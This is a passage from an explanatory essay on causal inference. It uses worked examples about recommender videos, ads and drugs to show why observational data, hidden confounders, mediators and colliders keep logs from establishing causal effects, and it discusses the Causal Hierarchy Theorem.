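# Why passively collected data cannot by itself establish causation: hidden confounders, feedback and missing counterfactuals

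## What a causal question asks and what a passive record contains

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that deals with the consequences of actions, such as whether a drug prevents a disease or what would happen to consumer spending if a central bank raised interest rates. Much of the data used to answer such questions is collected passively. Hospitals record what doctors prescribed and which patients recovered, and websites record what visitors clicked, but nobody arranged the prescriptions or the clicks to learn from them. Such records can be badly misleading about the effects of actions. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) use the old example of storks in *Causal Foundation Models*. European regions with more storks tend to have higher birth rates, so a model can predict births from storks quite well, but importing storks would not raise the birth rate.

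The mathematics of causal inference is about a century old and developed in several fields at once. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) traces three traditions. Statisticians started from Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on randomised experiments, which Donald Rubin extended to observational studies in 1974. Economists wrote systems of equations in which each variable has its own causes. The third tradition began with the geneticist Sewall Wright's arrow diagrams in 1921 and led to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's graphs in the 1990s. Readers need a little of each tradition's vocabulary, though the three are largely translatable into one another.

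### One log, three questions

A social-media company might log two values for each user. X is 1 if the app showed the user a certain recommended video and 0 if it did not. Y is 1 if the user came back the next day and 0 if not. Companies care about quantities like Y. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) describes a working system that chooses recommendations to shorten the time before people return.

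An analyst might ask an associational question, such as how likely a user who saw the video is to come back. The answer is a conditional probability, P(Y=1|X=1), which the analyst can estimate by counting rows.

The company's managers probably want to know instead what share of users would come back if the app showed everyone the video. This is an interventional question, and Pearl writes the share as P(Y=1|do(X=1)), where do(X=1) means setting X to 1 from outside, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it.

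Suppose that one user, Ana, saw the video and came back. Would she have come back without it? This is a counterfactual question because it concerns a situation that did not occur, while taking what happened to Ana as given.

The associational and interventional answers can differ because of how X gets its value. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes the ranking system of one of China's largest short-video platforms. The system infers each user's preferences from past engagement, predicts how long the user would watch each candidate video and whether they would like or share it, and combines the predictions into a score. The people who see a given video are therefore those whose history suggested they would enjoy it, and they may well enjoy the app in general and come back anyway. If 80 per cent of those who saw the video returned and 50 per cent of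 the others did, some or all of the 30-point gap could be due to differences between the two groups that existed before the video played.

Passive data, also called observational data, are records of a system in which the analyst did not set the value of the supposed cause. An intervention is the act of setting it. In an example from the textbook *Causal Reasoning Book*, assigning particular people to try a new feature is an intervention, but recording who found the feature for themselves is not, since heavy users are more likely to find it. *CSRec* (2024), a paper on recommender systems, uses the terms differently. It reserves "observational" for records of what users chose for themselves and counts their reactions to recommendations as interventional data. Calling the data interventional would be misleading for the question about Ana's video, because the machine set X based on the user's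 history, which also helps predict Y.

### Potential outcomes

Each user has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what the user would do after seeing the video, and Y(0) is what the same user would do without seeing it. The causal effect for that user is Y(1) − Y(0). When the outcome is yes or no, such as whether the user returns, the effect can take only three values, as *Online Evaluation Methods for the Causal Effect of Recommendations* (2021) notes. An effect of 1 means the user returns only if shown the video, 0 means the video makes no difference, and −1 means the user returns only if not shown it.

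What the log holds is

Y = X·Y(1) + (1 − X)·Y(0),

so that for each user it has one of the two potential outcomes and never both. Ana's row has Y(1) = 1 and nothing at all under Y(0). Her missing outcome, the one under the treatment she did not receive, is her counterfactual. (Many authors use "counterfactual" for both potential outcomes; the narrower sense is more useful.)

Since nobody can observe an individual effect directly, most studies aim to estimate the average causal effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the mean of the individual effects over a population. Stith and colleagues show that setting X to x gives every user the outcome Y(x), so P(Y|do(X=x)) is the distribution of Y(x), and the average causal effect equals P(Y=1|do(X=1)) − P(Y=1|do(X=0)). All of this assumes that Ana's outcome depends only on whether Ana saw the video. Wang and colleagues note that this assumption often fails in social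 networks. On an app with a share button, for example, Ana's outcome may also depend on whether her friends saw the video and shared it with her.

Answering the question about Ana takes more than an average. It requires P(Y(0)=1 | X=1, Y=1), the probability that someone who saw the video and returned would have returned without seeing it. Wang and colleagues borrow an example to distinguish this kind of question from an interventional one. Somebody offers you $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly. You say "heads" and lose. Because the coin is fair, a policy of saying "heads" rather than "tails" has zero effect on your average winnings. But given that you said "heads" and lost, saying "tails" would have won you $10,000.

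### Structural causal models and causal graphs

A structural causal model is a set of equations stating how each variable comes about from its causes and from unobserved background factors. If L stands for how much a user likes the app in general, a simple model of the log is

L = f_L(ε_L)
X = f_X(L, ε_X)
Y = f_Y(L, X, ε_Y),

where each ε collects the background factors that the model leaves unexplained. The equations look like ordinary regressions, but they carry an extra commitment: they also describe what happens when somebody interferes. To work out do(X=1), delete the equation for X, write X = 1 in its place and leave the other two alone. Leaving them alone is an assumption, and Wang and colleagues warn that it can fail, for example when giving people a treatment changes how they report the outcome.

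A causal graph is the same model with the formulas left out. It has a dot for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, in this case L → X, L → Y and X → Y. An intervention on X erases the arrows that point into X. Leaving out an arrow is also a claim that one variable has no direct effect on another.

One model can be used to answer all three kinds of question, and the answers can differ widely. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) give the example of an invented drug in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and nobody can observe who has it. Nearly all the resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and none of the others do. Doctors give the drug to nine in ten patients with high blood pressure and to one in ten of those without it. With the drug, every resistant patient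 survives and everyone else dies. Without it, 70 per cent of the resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive.

In the hospital's records the drug looks splendid: 74 per cent of treated patients survived, against 32 per cent of untreated ones. Yet if doctors gave the drug to everybody, 25 per cent would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40 per cent would. The drug kills people on balance. It looks good because doctors, without knowing it, gave it mostly to patients who were resistant. As for the untreated patients who died, only about 2 per cent of them would have lived had they taken it. (A theorem in the same work shows that this kind of separation between the levels is the normal case.)

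Sources disagree about whether causal questions need their own notation. *Causal Reasoning Book* says that probability theory cannot distinguish people who use a feature from people assigned to it, since both are written as P(Outcome | Feature = True). *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) holds that ordinary probability notation is perfectly adequate for both association and causal influence. It may well be right about the notation, since one can give the logged world and the world after the intervention separate variables and write plain probabilities about each. But the modeller still has to state which features of the first world carry over to the second, and the log does not contain that information. The do-operator is then a useful convenience, because it makes it hard to forget which world a probability belongs to.

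### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Other variables in the log will correlate with both X and Y. How an analyst should treat each one depends on its position in the causal graph.

| Variable | Place in the graph | Example from the video log |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Common cause of X and Y | People who open the app ten times a day get more recommendations and return anyway |
| Mediator | Step between X and Y | The video leads a user to follow its creator, whose next post brings the user back |
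| Collider | Common effect of X and Y | The company sends a survey to anyone who saw the video or came back |

To estimate the video's total effect, an analyst should adjust for the confounder by comparing users with the same habits and then averaging the results. Adjusting for the mediator is a mistake, because a comparison among users who all follow the creator leaves out the part of the effect that occurs through following.

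The collider is unusual because selecting on it can create an association where there is no effect. Suppose the video has no effect, the survey goes only to users who saw the video or came back, and the analyst studies only people who received the survey. Everyone in that group who did not see the video must have come back, so the return rate among the unexposed is 100 per cent and the video appears to drive users away. The same bias arises when the selection happens before the analyst gets the data. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* gives the example of childhood social class and school grades, which both affect the level of education a person has reached by age 25. A study that recruits only graduates will distort the relation between class and grades.

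These mistakes have happened in real research. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, describe the "birthweight paradox". Among babies of low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked in pregnancy die less often than those whose mothers did not. Smoking does not protect them. It lowers birthweight, which makes birthweight a mediator, and the usual explanation is that birthweight is also a collider: if the mother of a small baby did not smoke, the baby is small for some other reason, and several of those reasons are more dangerous. A procedure that chose variables by strength of association would include birthweight, and recognizing that it should be left out requires some knowledge of pregnancy.

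### Why accurate prediction is not enough

The standard test of a predictive model is to fit it on part of the data and check its predictions against the rest. A model that passes has learned something real about P(Y|X), or about the probability of Y given X and a user's whole history. But the held-out data come from the same process as the training data, with the same ranking system determining who sees what, so the test measures how well the model predicts while that system remains in use.

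*Causal Reasoning Book* gives the example of a farmer who has always irrigated on very hot days, so the records show moist soil on those days. A model trained on the records forecasts moist soil for the next hot day, and the same forecast would have been correct every time in the past. But if the farmer reads the forecast and decides not to irrigate, the crop dries out, because the soil was moist on hot days only when the farmer irrigated.

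A causal estimate also cannot be checked against held-out data. A prediction of Y can be compared with the recorded Y, but checking an estimate of Y(1) − Y(0) would require both values for the same user, and no row contains both. Hernán and colleagues conclude that no metric computed from the data can assess the accuracy of a causal estimate, even when every measurement is perfect. They also point out that good forecasts give little guidance on what to do. For example, a previous hospital stay helps predict death in heart patients, but this does not imply that admitting fewer patients would save lives. Similarly, a subscription business may know which customers are about to leave without knowing what would keep them.

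Hernán and colleagues do allow an exception. In the board game Go, a program that only predicts can work out what any move would lead to, because the rules supply the causal knowledge and the program can play as many games as needed. They also put self-driving cars in this class, which seems more doubtful, since the laws of physics describe how a car brakes better than they describe how other drivers behave.

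### What the claim is

Passively collected data cannot by itself establish causation. Even if a log has enough rows to reveal the joint distribution of everything recorded in it precisely, that distribution does not determine P(Y|do(X)) without either assumptions about how the rows were generated or data from an intervention. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (Sosa and Betancourt, 2026) extends the point to bigger models, longer computation and more capable AI, none of which can recover a quantity that the observable distribution does not determine. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical series of large, representative studies which all find that people with more bookshelves have healthier gums. Repeating the study makes the association more certain, but wealth and education explain both the bookshelves and the healthier gums,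 and adding shelves would not improve anyone's gums.

Passive data can support causal conclusions when combined with further assumptions. According to Hernán and colleagues, the founders of modern statistics ruled early in the twentieth century that such conclusions could come only from randomised experiments. That rule was too strict, and working scientists ignored it. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) used only the browsing logs of 2.1 million people who visited Amazon. A shopper who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway, so counting clicks exaggerates the effect of recommendations. The researchers found over 4,000 products whose traffic suddenly jumped while direct visits to the items recommended beside them stayed flat. Assuming that underlying demand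 for the recommended items had stayed flat too, they concluded that at least 75 per cent of the clicks on recommendations would probably have happened without them. This causal finding is only as reliable as the assumption about demand.

Experiments can also go wrong. Their main advantage is that random assignment is unrelated to people's habits, but experimenters have to actually randomize and stick to the result. *Causal Reasoning Book* mentions experimenters who give one treatment to everyone arriving on Monday and another to everyone arriving on Tuesday, so the assignment depends on people's reasons for coming on a particular day. In some early drug trials, patients who aroused the staff's sympathy were more likely to get the treatment, which is one reason trials now hide the assignment from the people who deal with the patients.

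## The argument that the same data fit different causes

The case against reading causes straight off a log has four steps:

1. To make a causal claim is to say what an intervention would do.
2. For any distribution of passive data, several causal models would produce exactly that distribution.
3. Those models disagree about interventions.
4. The distribution alone therefore cannot show which causal claim is true.

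David Hume expressed the worry behind this argument in 1748, when he wrote that "nature has kept us at a great distance from all her secrets", a line that Bareinboim and colleagues quote next to a similar one from John Locke. Neither philosopher could prove that different causal models can fit the same data, but this is now a theorem, and a small example is enough to see why it holds.

### One table and four models

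Suppose that the social-media company's log covers 1,000 users.

| | Came back | Did not come back |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the video | 400 | 100 |
| Did not see it | 100 | 400 |

Eighty per cent of the users who saw the video returned, compared with 20 per cent of those who did not. To set aside sampling error, we can treat these shares as exact probabilities, with P(X=1, Y=1) = 0.4, for example. At least four different causal structures could produce them.

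In the video model, the app tosses a coin to decide who sees the video. A user returns with probability 0.8 after seeing it and 0.2 otherwise. Half of all users see it, so the share who see it and return is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, or 400 users in 1,000. The same method gives the correct counts for the other three cells. If everyone saw the video, 80 per cent of users would return, compared with 20 per cent if nobody saw it, so the effect is +0.6.

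In the hidden-trait model, users differ in a trait U that the log does not record. Half of them are fans of short videos (U = 1), and the ranking system identifies fans so accurately that it shows the video to all of them and to nobody else, so X = U. Fans return with probability 0.8 and other users with probability 0.2, whether or not they see this video. The share of users who see it and return is again 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. But the return rate would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 whether the company showed the video to everyone or to no one, so the video has no effect on the return rate.

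The disposition model reverses the dependence. Half of the users will return tomorrow whatever happens, perhaps because they are halfway through a series, and the other half will not. The ranking system predicts each user's group from their history, is right 80 per cent of the time in each group, and shows the video to those it predicts will return. It therefore shows the video to 80 per cent of those who will return and 20 per cent of those who will not, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the top row. Here too the effect is zero, because seeing the video does not change whether a user returns.

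The last of the four, the backfire model, keeps the fans and the rule X = U but lets the video do harm. The probability of returning depends on both the user and the video:

| | Fans (U = 1) | Other users (U = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the video | 0.8 | 0 |
| Does not see it | 1 | 0.2 |

Perhaps the video satisfies a craving that would otherwise bring every fan back, and irritates everyone else so much that none of them return. Since only fans see it, the log contains fans who saw the video (80 per cent return) and other users who did not (20 per cent return), as before. Showing it to everyone would give a return rate of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. Showing it to no one would give 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The effect of showing it to everyone rather than no one is therefore −0.2, a loss of one user in five.

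| Model | Return if all 1,000 see the video | Return if none see it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 800 | 200 | +0.6 |
| Hidden trait | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Disposition | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Backfire | 400 | 600 | −0.2 |

The backfire model is contrived, but it shows why models with different effects can fit the same log. Two of its four probabilities are for fans who miss the video and other users who see it, and neither case occurs while the ranking system is running. The log has no data on these two probabilities, so a modeller can set them to any values and, by varying them, get any effect from −0.2 to +0.8.

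### Why more data would not help

All four models give the four kinds of row the same probabilities: 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. If each user's row is an independent draw, any given log, of any length, also has the same probability under all four models. So an analyst who starts out thinking the video model and the hidden-trait model are equally likely should still think so after a billion rows.

A longer log measures the gap between viewers and non-viewers more precisely, but it doesn't help choose between the four models, because they all predict the same gap. With 1,000 users, the 60-point gap has a margin of error of about 5 points, and with a million users the margin is under 0.2 points.

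Recording another variable sometimes helps, but not always, as a three-variable example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows. The example can be restated with three lamps, A, B and C. In one building, A goes on or off at random, B copies A with a 10 per cent chance of error, and C copies B with the same chance of error. In another building, C goes on or off at random, B copies C, and A copies B, with the same error rates. The records from the two buildings are identical in every respect, including the fact that anyone who knows the state of B learns nothing more about C by looking at A. But if someone switches A on by hand, C lights up with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 in the first building, while in the second it is unaffected and still lights up half the time.

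An experiment on the video would be far more informative. Suppose the company tossed a coin for each of 1,000 users to decide who saw the video. Under the video model, it should expect about 400 returns among the 500 or so who saw it and 100 among the rest. Under the backfire model, it should expect about 200 and 300, and under either the hidden-trait model or the disposition model, about 250 in each group. The experiment would not separate those last two models, but managers would not need that distinction to decide whether to promote the video.

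### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

The Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues published in a 2022 volume on Pearl's work, extends the point beyond a single table. Informally, the theorem is that for almost any structural causal model, associational, interventional and counterfactual questions form three distinct layers, and even complete knowledge of one layer is not enough to answer every question at the next.

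The theorem covers all structural causal models without causal loops over a fixed, finite set of recorded variables, each with finitely many values. One of these is the true model, M*. A higher layer collapses to a lower one, relative to M*, if every model that agrees with M* on all statements at the lower layer also agrees with it on all statements at the higher one. Models that agree about every counterfactual count as a single model, encoded as a point in a space with finitely many dimensions. The theorem is that the points at which any collapse occurs form a set of Lebesgue measure zero.

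Lebesgue measure extends the ordinary idea of length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. A line with no width on a sheet of paper has zero area, so a dart thrown at random would hit it with probability zero, even though the line exists. Collapse also has measure zero, meaning that it can happen but requires an exact coincidence. If X is a coin toss and Y copies it, experiments show that setting X to 1 always produces Y = 1 and setting X to 0 always produces Y = 0. Both potential outcomes of every unit are then known, which settles every counterfactual. If the copying has even a small random error, some counterfactuals become uncertain again.

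Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the interventional layer never collapses to the associational one, for any model. This is the part of the theorem that matters for passive data. The part about experiments and counterfactuals is weaker because it allows a narrow set of exceptions. One could fairly object to that part on the grounds that nature does not pick its mechanisms at random and that exact copying is common, at least in machines, but the objection does not affect the result for passive data.

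"Never collapses" means that some interventional question always stays open, though not necessarily all of them. An app that already shows a video to every user has a record of what happens when everyone sees it, but not of what would happen if nobody did.

The proof is constructive and simple enough to carry out on the table of 1,000 users. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) begin by building a model with no causal effects, using an idea from a 1981 paper by Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti. For the 1,000 users, the model can be pictured as an urn of cards, one per user: 400 read "sees the video, returns", 100 read "sees the video, does not return", and so on. Each user draws a card and does what is on it. If somebody forces a user to see the video, the card still determines whether the user returns, so the video has no effect. The same construction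 works for any distribution, so the hospital records of the invented drug, for example, could have come from a world in which the drug did nothing.

Adding the line "would not return without it" to the 400 cards that read "sees the video, returns" produces a rival explanation. All 400 of these users see the video, so the added line never applies and the log stays the same. But if the company withheld the video from everyone, only 100 users would now return instead of 500, while showing it to everyone would still bring back 500. The effect has gone from zero to +0.4. Every distribution has at least one combination of values with a probability above zero, so there are always some cards that can be changed this way.

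Experimental results can likewise fit different counterfactuals. Suppose a randomised trial finds that half of patients recover with a treatment and half recover without it. The treatment may make no difference to anybody. Alternatively, it may be that 40 per cent recover regardless, 40 per cent never recover, 10 per cent recover only if treated and 10 per cent only if untreated. The trial result would be the same in both cases, since 40 + 10 = 50 per cent recover in each arm. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies a finite version of the problem without randomness, in which two models fit one individual's whole recorded history but predict different results from interventions. It quantifies how far beyond the record one has to go to tell the models apart.

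### Are causal claims really about interventions?

The argument's first step depends partly on how causation is defined, and someone could reject it. A person who thinks causation is nothing more than regular association would say the table already establishes it. Adopting that definition would not help the managers, who still want to know what happens if the app shows everyone the video. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the same classification, uses the example of a shop that is thinking of doubling its prices. Sales records show what customers bought at the old prices, but customers may behave quite differently when the prices change.

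Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge that Tim Maudlin has questioned whether the interventional layer is meaningful and that Philip Dawid has questioned the counterfactual layer. The meaning of a causal claim also depends on the kind of intervention, since forcing every user to watch a video is different from moving it slightly up the ranking. These doubts are reasons to state the causal question more precisely, but they don't make the log more useful for answering it.

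### Does time order exclude the rivals?

Users come back the day after the video plays, so the return cannot have caused the exposure. This rules out any model with an arrow from Y to X, but it leaves all four models above in place, because the fans were already fans, and the users with a series to finish were already halfway through it, before the ranking system chose anything. The urn construction also keeps to a fixed order. Ibeling and Icard show that the whole theorem still holds when the analyst knows the time order of all the variables and considers only models that respect it.

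If X comes before Y and the two have no common cause, then the effect in the table must be +0.6. But this conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that there is no common cause, which counting the four cells cannot confirm.

### Does simplicity favour one?

Simplicity counts against the backfire model, which needs five probabilities (one for the share of fans and four for the chance of returning), while each of the other models needs three. Because the others need the same number, simplicity gives no reason to prefer the video model, with an effect of +0.6, over the hidden-trait model, with an effect of zero, or the reverse.

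A rule against unobserved variables is not a reliable way to choose between the models. It would select the video model, but it would also make storks a cause of births and bookshelves a cause of healthy gums, when an unrecorded variable explains the correlation in each case. A hidden common cause is also plausible on an app whose ranking system selects viewers by their tastes.

Simplicity is more useful for ruling out explanations in which causes happen to combine to hide an effect. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a treatment that looks useless in the records. Two fair coins are flipped for each patient. The patient gets the treatment if the coins match, and recovers if the first coin is heads. A patient whose first coin is tails and second is heads would also recover if treated, but normally never is, because the coins don't match. Treatment and recovery are therefore independent in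 the records, yet if a doctor treated everyone, three quarters of patients would recover instead of half.

Many researchers exclude models like this by assuming faithfulness, the principle that causally connected variables are also statistically dependent. A common defence is that, for any given causal graph, unfaithful models have measure zero. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem uses the same notion of rarity, and Ibeling and Icard warn that not all negligible sets are alike and that excluding one needs further justification. Faithfulness gives no reason to prefer any of the four models for the video table, because all of them connect X and Y, which are strongly dependent in the log.

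### "No causes in, no causes out"

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summed up the lesson in the slogan "no causes in, no causes out". Her book *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (Cartwright, 1994; first published 1989) treats probabilities as an instrument for measuring capacities, or what things have the power to bring about. Much of the book's opening discusses the assumptions that make this instrument reliable, using early econometrics as the model. Similarly, the height of the mercury in a thermometer is evidence about temperature only for someone who already accepts that mercury expands when it gets hot.

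Pearl has been more hopeful. *A Theory of Inferred Causation* (Pearl, 2013) traces the dream of learning causal relationships from raw data back to Hume and dates its serious mathematical treatment to the mid-1980s. In this approach, an analyst applies Occam's razor by considering only the simplest causal graphs that fit the data, and accepts only the arrows that all of them share. This can identify some causes without any knowledge of the particular subject. It does require the general assumptions that there are no causal loops, that a variable's direct causes screen it off from everything except its own effects, and that faithfulness holds.

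For example, suppose a building's records show that kitchen smoke and power surges are unrelated, but that the fire alarm goes off more often when either occurs. If the alarm caused the smoke, anything connected with the alarm should also be connected with the smoke, but surges are not. Under Pearl's assumptions, the alarm therefore causes neither the smoke nor, by the same reasoning, the surges. This causal conclusion is modest, but reaching it requires no prior knowledge of fire alarms. Computer programs can search for such patterns among large numbers of variables. With only two variables, as in the video table, there is no such pattern to find.

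The dispute is about whether such general assumptions count as "causes in". They name no particular cause, which favours Pearl. But each is a claim about how causes show up in probabilities, and it cannot be established from the probabilities alone. Pearl has accepted this. He wrote elsewhere that behind every causal conclusion there is some causal assumption that observational studies cannot test, and he cited Cartwright's slogan in support. The two differ mostly over how general the assumptions can be. Cartwright thinks that the word "cause" covers many different arrangements, so we should not expect a single method of inference to suit them all.

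Even the builders of general methods are close to Cartwright on the basics. In *Rabbit Hunting*, Glymour credits Cartwright's 1979 essay with clearly distinguishing causal relations from associations and tying causal relations to strategies of action. He and his students began work on their own theory without appreciating the essay, but he says the theory absorbed some of its concerns. Cartwright's slogan, "no causes in, no causes out", seems right if "causes in" includes assumptions as general as faithfulness, and wrong if it means that an analyst must already know some specific cause of the outcome. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem supports only the first, weaker reading.

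Researchers cannot test the assumptions on the video log, because any test that uses only its rows has exactly the same chance of passing under all four models. Ibeling and Icard prove something similar for experimental data. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some series of tests would be certain to confirm it in the long run when it is true, while keeping the risk of wrongly confirming it below a fixed limit. No assumption strong enough to settle every counterfactual can meet this lenient standard, even for a researcher who sees the results of every conceivable experiment. An assumption can still be well supported, but the support has to come from other sources, such as knowledge of how the system works.

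Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a footnote that their theorem is not a general impossibility result for causal inference. They say that some of the field's most celebrated results identify the conditions under which passive data do yield causal conclusions. For instance, Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, work out exactly which causal questions an analyst can answer once the causal graph is given. In parts of physics and molecular biology, scientists know the mechanisms well enough to calculate the effect of an intervention directly.

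The same kind of knowledge could help in interpreting the video log. If the company's engineers confirmed that the app had picked its viewers by coin toss, the 1,000 rows would be enough to estimate the effect at about +0.6. If they said that it had ranked users by past engagement, the same rows would not be enough to determine the sign of the effect.

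## Hidden confounders, and how far adjustment removes them on social media

When a ranking system picks viewers by their past engagement, an analyst can adjust for this by comparing viewers with non-viewers who had the same past engagement. Adjustment gives the right answer if the log records every confounder. Social media is a good place to test how well it works in practice, because platforms log thousands of facts about each user and run experiments large enough to check the results.

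### An advertisement that does nothing

Suppose a platform shows some users an ad for running shoes, and the ad has no effect. Of 1,000 heavy users, 80 per cent see the ad because they are online so much, and 20 per cent buy the shoes whether they see it or not. Of 1,000 light users, 20 per cent see it and 5 per cent buy the shoes regardless.

| | Saw the ad | Of these, bought | Did not see it | Of these, bought |
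|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Light users | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 40 (5%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 170 (17%) | 1,000 | 80 (8%) |

Within each usage group, people who saw the ad bought shoes at the same rate as people who did not. In the bottom row, which combines the groups, those who saw the ad bought at more than twice the rate because four fifths of them were heavy users, compared with one fifth of those who did not see it, and heavy users buy more shoes anyway.

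To get one figure for the whole population, the analyst averages the rates within the groups, weighting each group by its share of all users. If Z stands for the recorded characteristics (usage, in this case), the adjustment formula is

P(Y=1|do(X=x)) = Σ_z P(Y=1|X=x, Z=z) · P(Z=z).

For x = 1 this comes to 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent, and for x = 0 it comes to the same, so the estimated effect is zero. The misleading 17 per cent comes from weighting the same two purchase rates by 0.8 and 0.2, the shares of heavy and light users among people who saw the ad.

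In practice a platform has to infer who is a heavy user, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose it mislabels 20 per cent of each group. The users labelled heavy are then 800 heavy users and 200 light ones. Of these, 680 saw the ad (640 heavy and 40 light), and 130 of those 680 bought, or 19.1 per cent. The other 320 did not see it (160 heavy and 160 light), and 40 of them bought, or 12.5 per cent. That leaves a false gap of 6.6 percentage points. The users labelled light have a gap of the same size, between 12.5 and 5.9 per cent.

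So a label that is right four times out of five removes only about a quarter of the original 9-point error, because exposure still predicts usage among users with the same label. For example, a user labelled heavy who never saw the ad is as likely to be a mislabelled light user as a heavy one.

### The assumption behind the formula

The formula depends on a substitution. To find out how many users in a group would buy if all of them saw the ad, the analyst needs Y(1) for the whole group, but the log has it only for those who did see the ad. The analyst therefore lets them stand in for the rest:

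P(Y(1)=1|Z=z) = P(Y(1)=1|X=1, Z=z) = P(Y=1|X=1, Z=z).

The second equality holds because Y(1) is the outcome we observe for people who saw the ad. The first holds if, among users with the same recorded characteristics, seeing the ad is independent of what a user would do with or without it. This is the no-hidden-confounder assumption, which many authors call unconfoundedness and write as (Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ X | Z. The formula also needs overlap, because if everyone in a group saw the ad, there is nobody in that group to compare them with.

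An analyst can roughly check overlap by counting, but counting cannot check the assumption that there are no hidden confounders. For the heavy users, that assumption implies that the 800 who saw the ad would have bought at a rate of 20 per cent without it, as the other 200 did. Nobody recorded what those 800 people would have done without the ad. Perhaps they would have bought at 20 per cent anyway, and the ad had no effect. Or perhaps many of them had bought shoes the month before, and only 12 per cent of the 800 would have bought without the ad, in which case it raised their rate by 8 points. The table would be identical either way. Hidden confounders can therefore hide a real effect as easily as they can produce a false one.

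Tjandra, Chang and colleagues (2026) write in *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea*, a guide for medical researchers, that the assumption cannot be verified from observational data. They recommend treating the results of such analyses as hypotheses to test in trials. Machine learning can estimate P(Y=1|X=x, Z=z) more accurately when Z contains thousands of variables, but this does not affect whether the first equality holds.

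### How large is the error?

For straight-line models there is an exact answer. Let U be the variable that the analyst lacks. The "long" regression includes it:

Y = α + βX + γU + error.

The "short" regression leaves U out. Its coefficient on X is not β but

β + γδ,

where δ is the difference in the average value of U between people with X = 1 and people with X = 0. The second term, γδ, is the omitted-variable bias. In the shoe example, let U be 1 for heavy users and 0 for light ones. Heavy users buy at a rate 15 points higher, so γ = 0.15. They make up 80 per cent of those who saw the ad and 20 per cent of those who did not, so δ = 0.6. The true effect β is zero, and the bias is 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09, which is the 9-point gap in the table.

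In the formula, the bias depends on the imbalance in U that remains after adjusting for the recorded variables, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains. Among users labelled heavy, 94 per cent of those who saw the ad really are heavy users, compared with 50 per cent of those who did not. Adjusting for the noisy label therefore reduces the imbalance only from 0.6 to 0.44, which leaves a bias of 0.15 × 0.44 = 0.066.

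*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces the general result to a 1938 paper by Cochran and a special case to Fisher in 1925. It points out that the result is pure linear algebra, so it holds for any columns of numbers. It takes a separate, causal claim to say that β in the long regression is the effect of X. *Long Story Short* (2021) extends the idea to machine-learning models that do not assume linear relationships, and the bias keeps a fairly simple form.

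A variable has to be linked to both exposure and outcome to cause this bias. A love of running that the platform cannot detect, and that is unrelated to how much people use the app, would affect sales without distorting the comparison. The bias can also be negative. If the platform mostly shows the ad to customers who have lost interest in the brand, then δ and γ have opposite signs and a good ad may look useless or harmful. Analysts sometimes use the formula in reverse to work out how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a result, which is known as sensitivity analysis.

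### Controls that create errors

Missing variables cause bias, but adjusting for everything in the log can also make a correct answer wrong.

Suppose a better ad goes to 1,000 of 2,000 users, chosen at random, so there is no confounding. The ad works only by sending people to the shop's website, which makes visiting the site a mediator. Of those who see the ad, 400 visit the site, compared with 100 of the others. In both halves, 30 per cent of visitors and 2 per cent of non-visitors buy. The ad therefore produces 120 + 12 = 132 sales in one half, against 30 + 18 = 48 in the other, an effect of 8.4 percentage points. An analyst who adjusts for visiting the site will compare visitors with visitors and non-visitors with non-visitors, find no difference in either comparison, and wrongly conclude that the ad does nothing.

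Adjusting for a collider can cause the opposite error, an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose another ad, again assigned by coin toss, has no influence on sales, and 100 people in each half buy. All the buyers then follow the brand's page, as do 20 per cent of the non-buyers who saw the ad and 5 per cent of those who did not. Among the page's followers, 280 saw the ad, and 100 of them bought (36 per cent). Another 145 did not see it, and 100 of them bought (69 per cent). Among followers, the ad seems to cut sales almost in half, since most of those who never saw it followed the page because they had bought. Applying the adjustment formula to followers and non-followers gives an effect of −7 percentage points, while the raw comparison of the two halves gives the correct answer, zero.

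Tjandra and colleagues advise using only variables measured before the treatment. That rule would have excluded both website visits and page follows, but it does not exclude every collider. On social networks, one of the most important colliders usually exists before the treatment.

### Do friends influence each other, or are they just alike?

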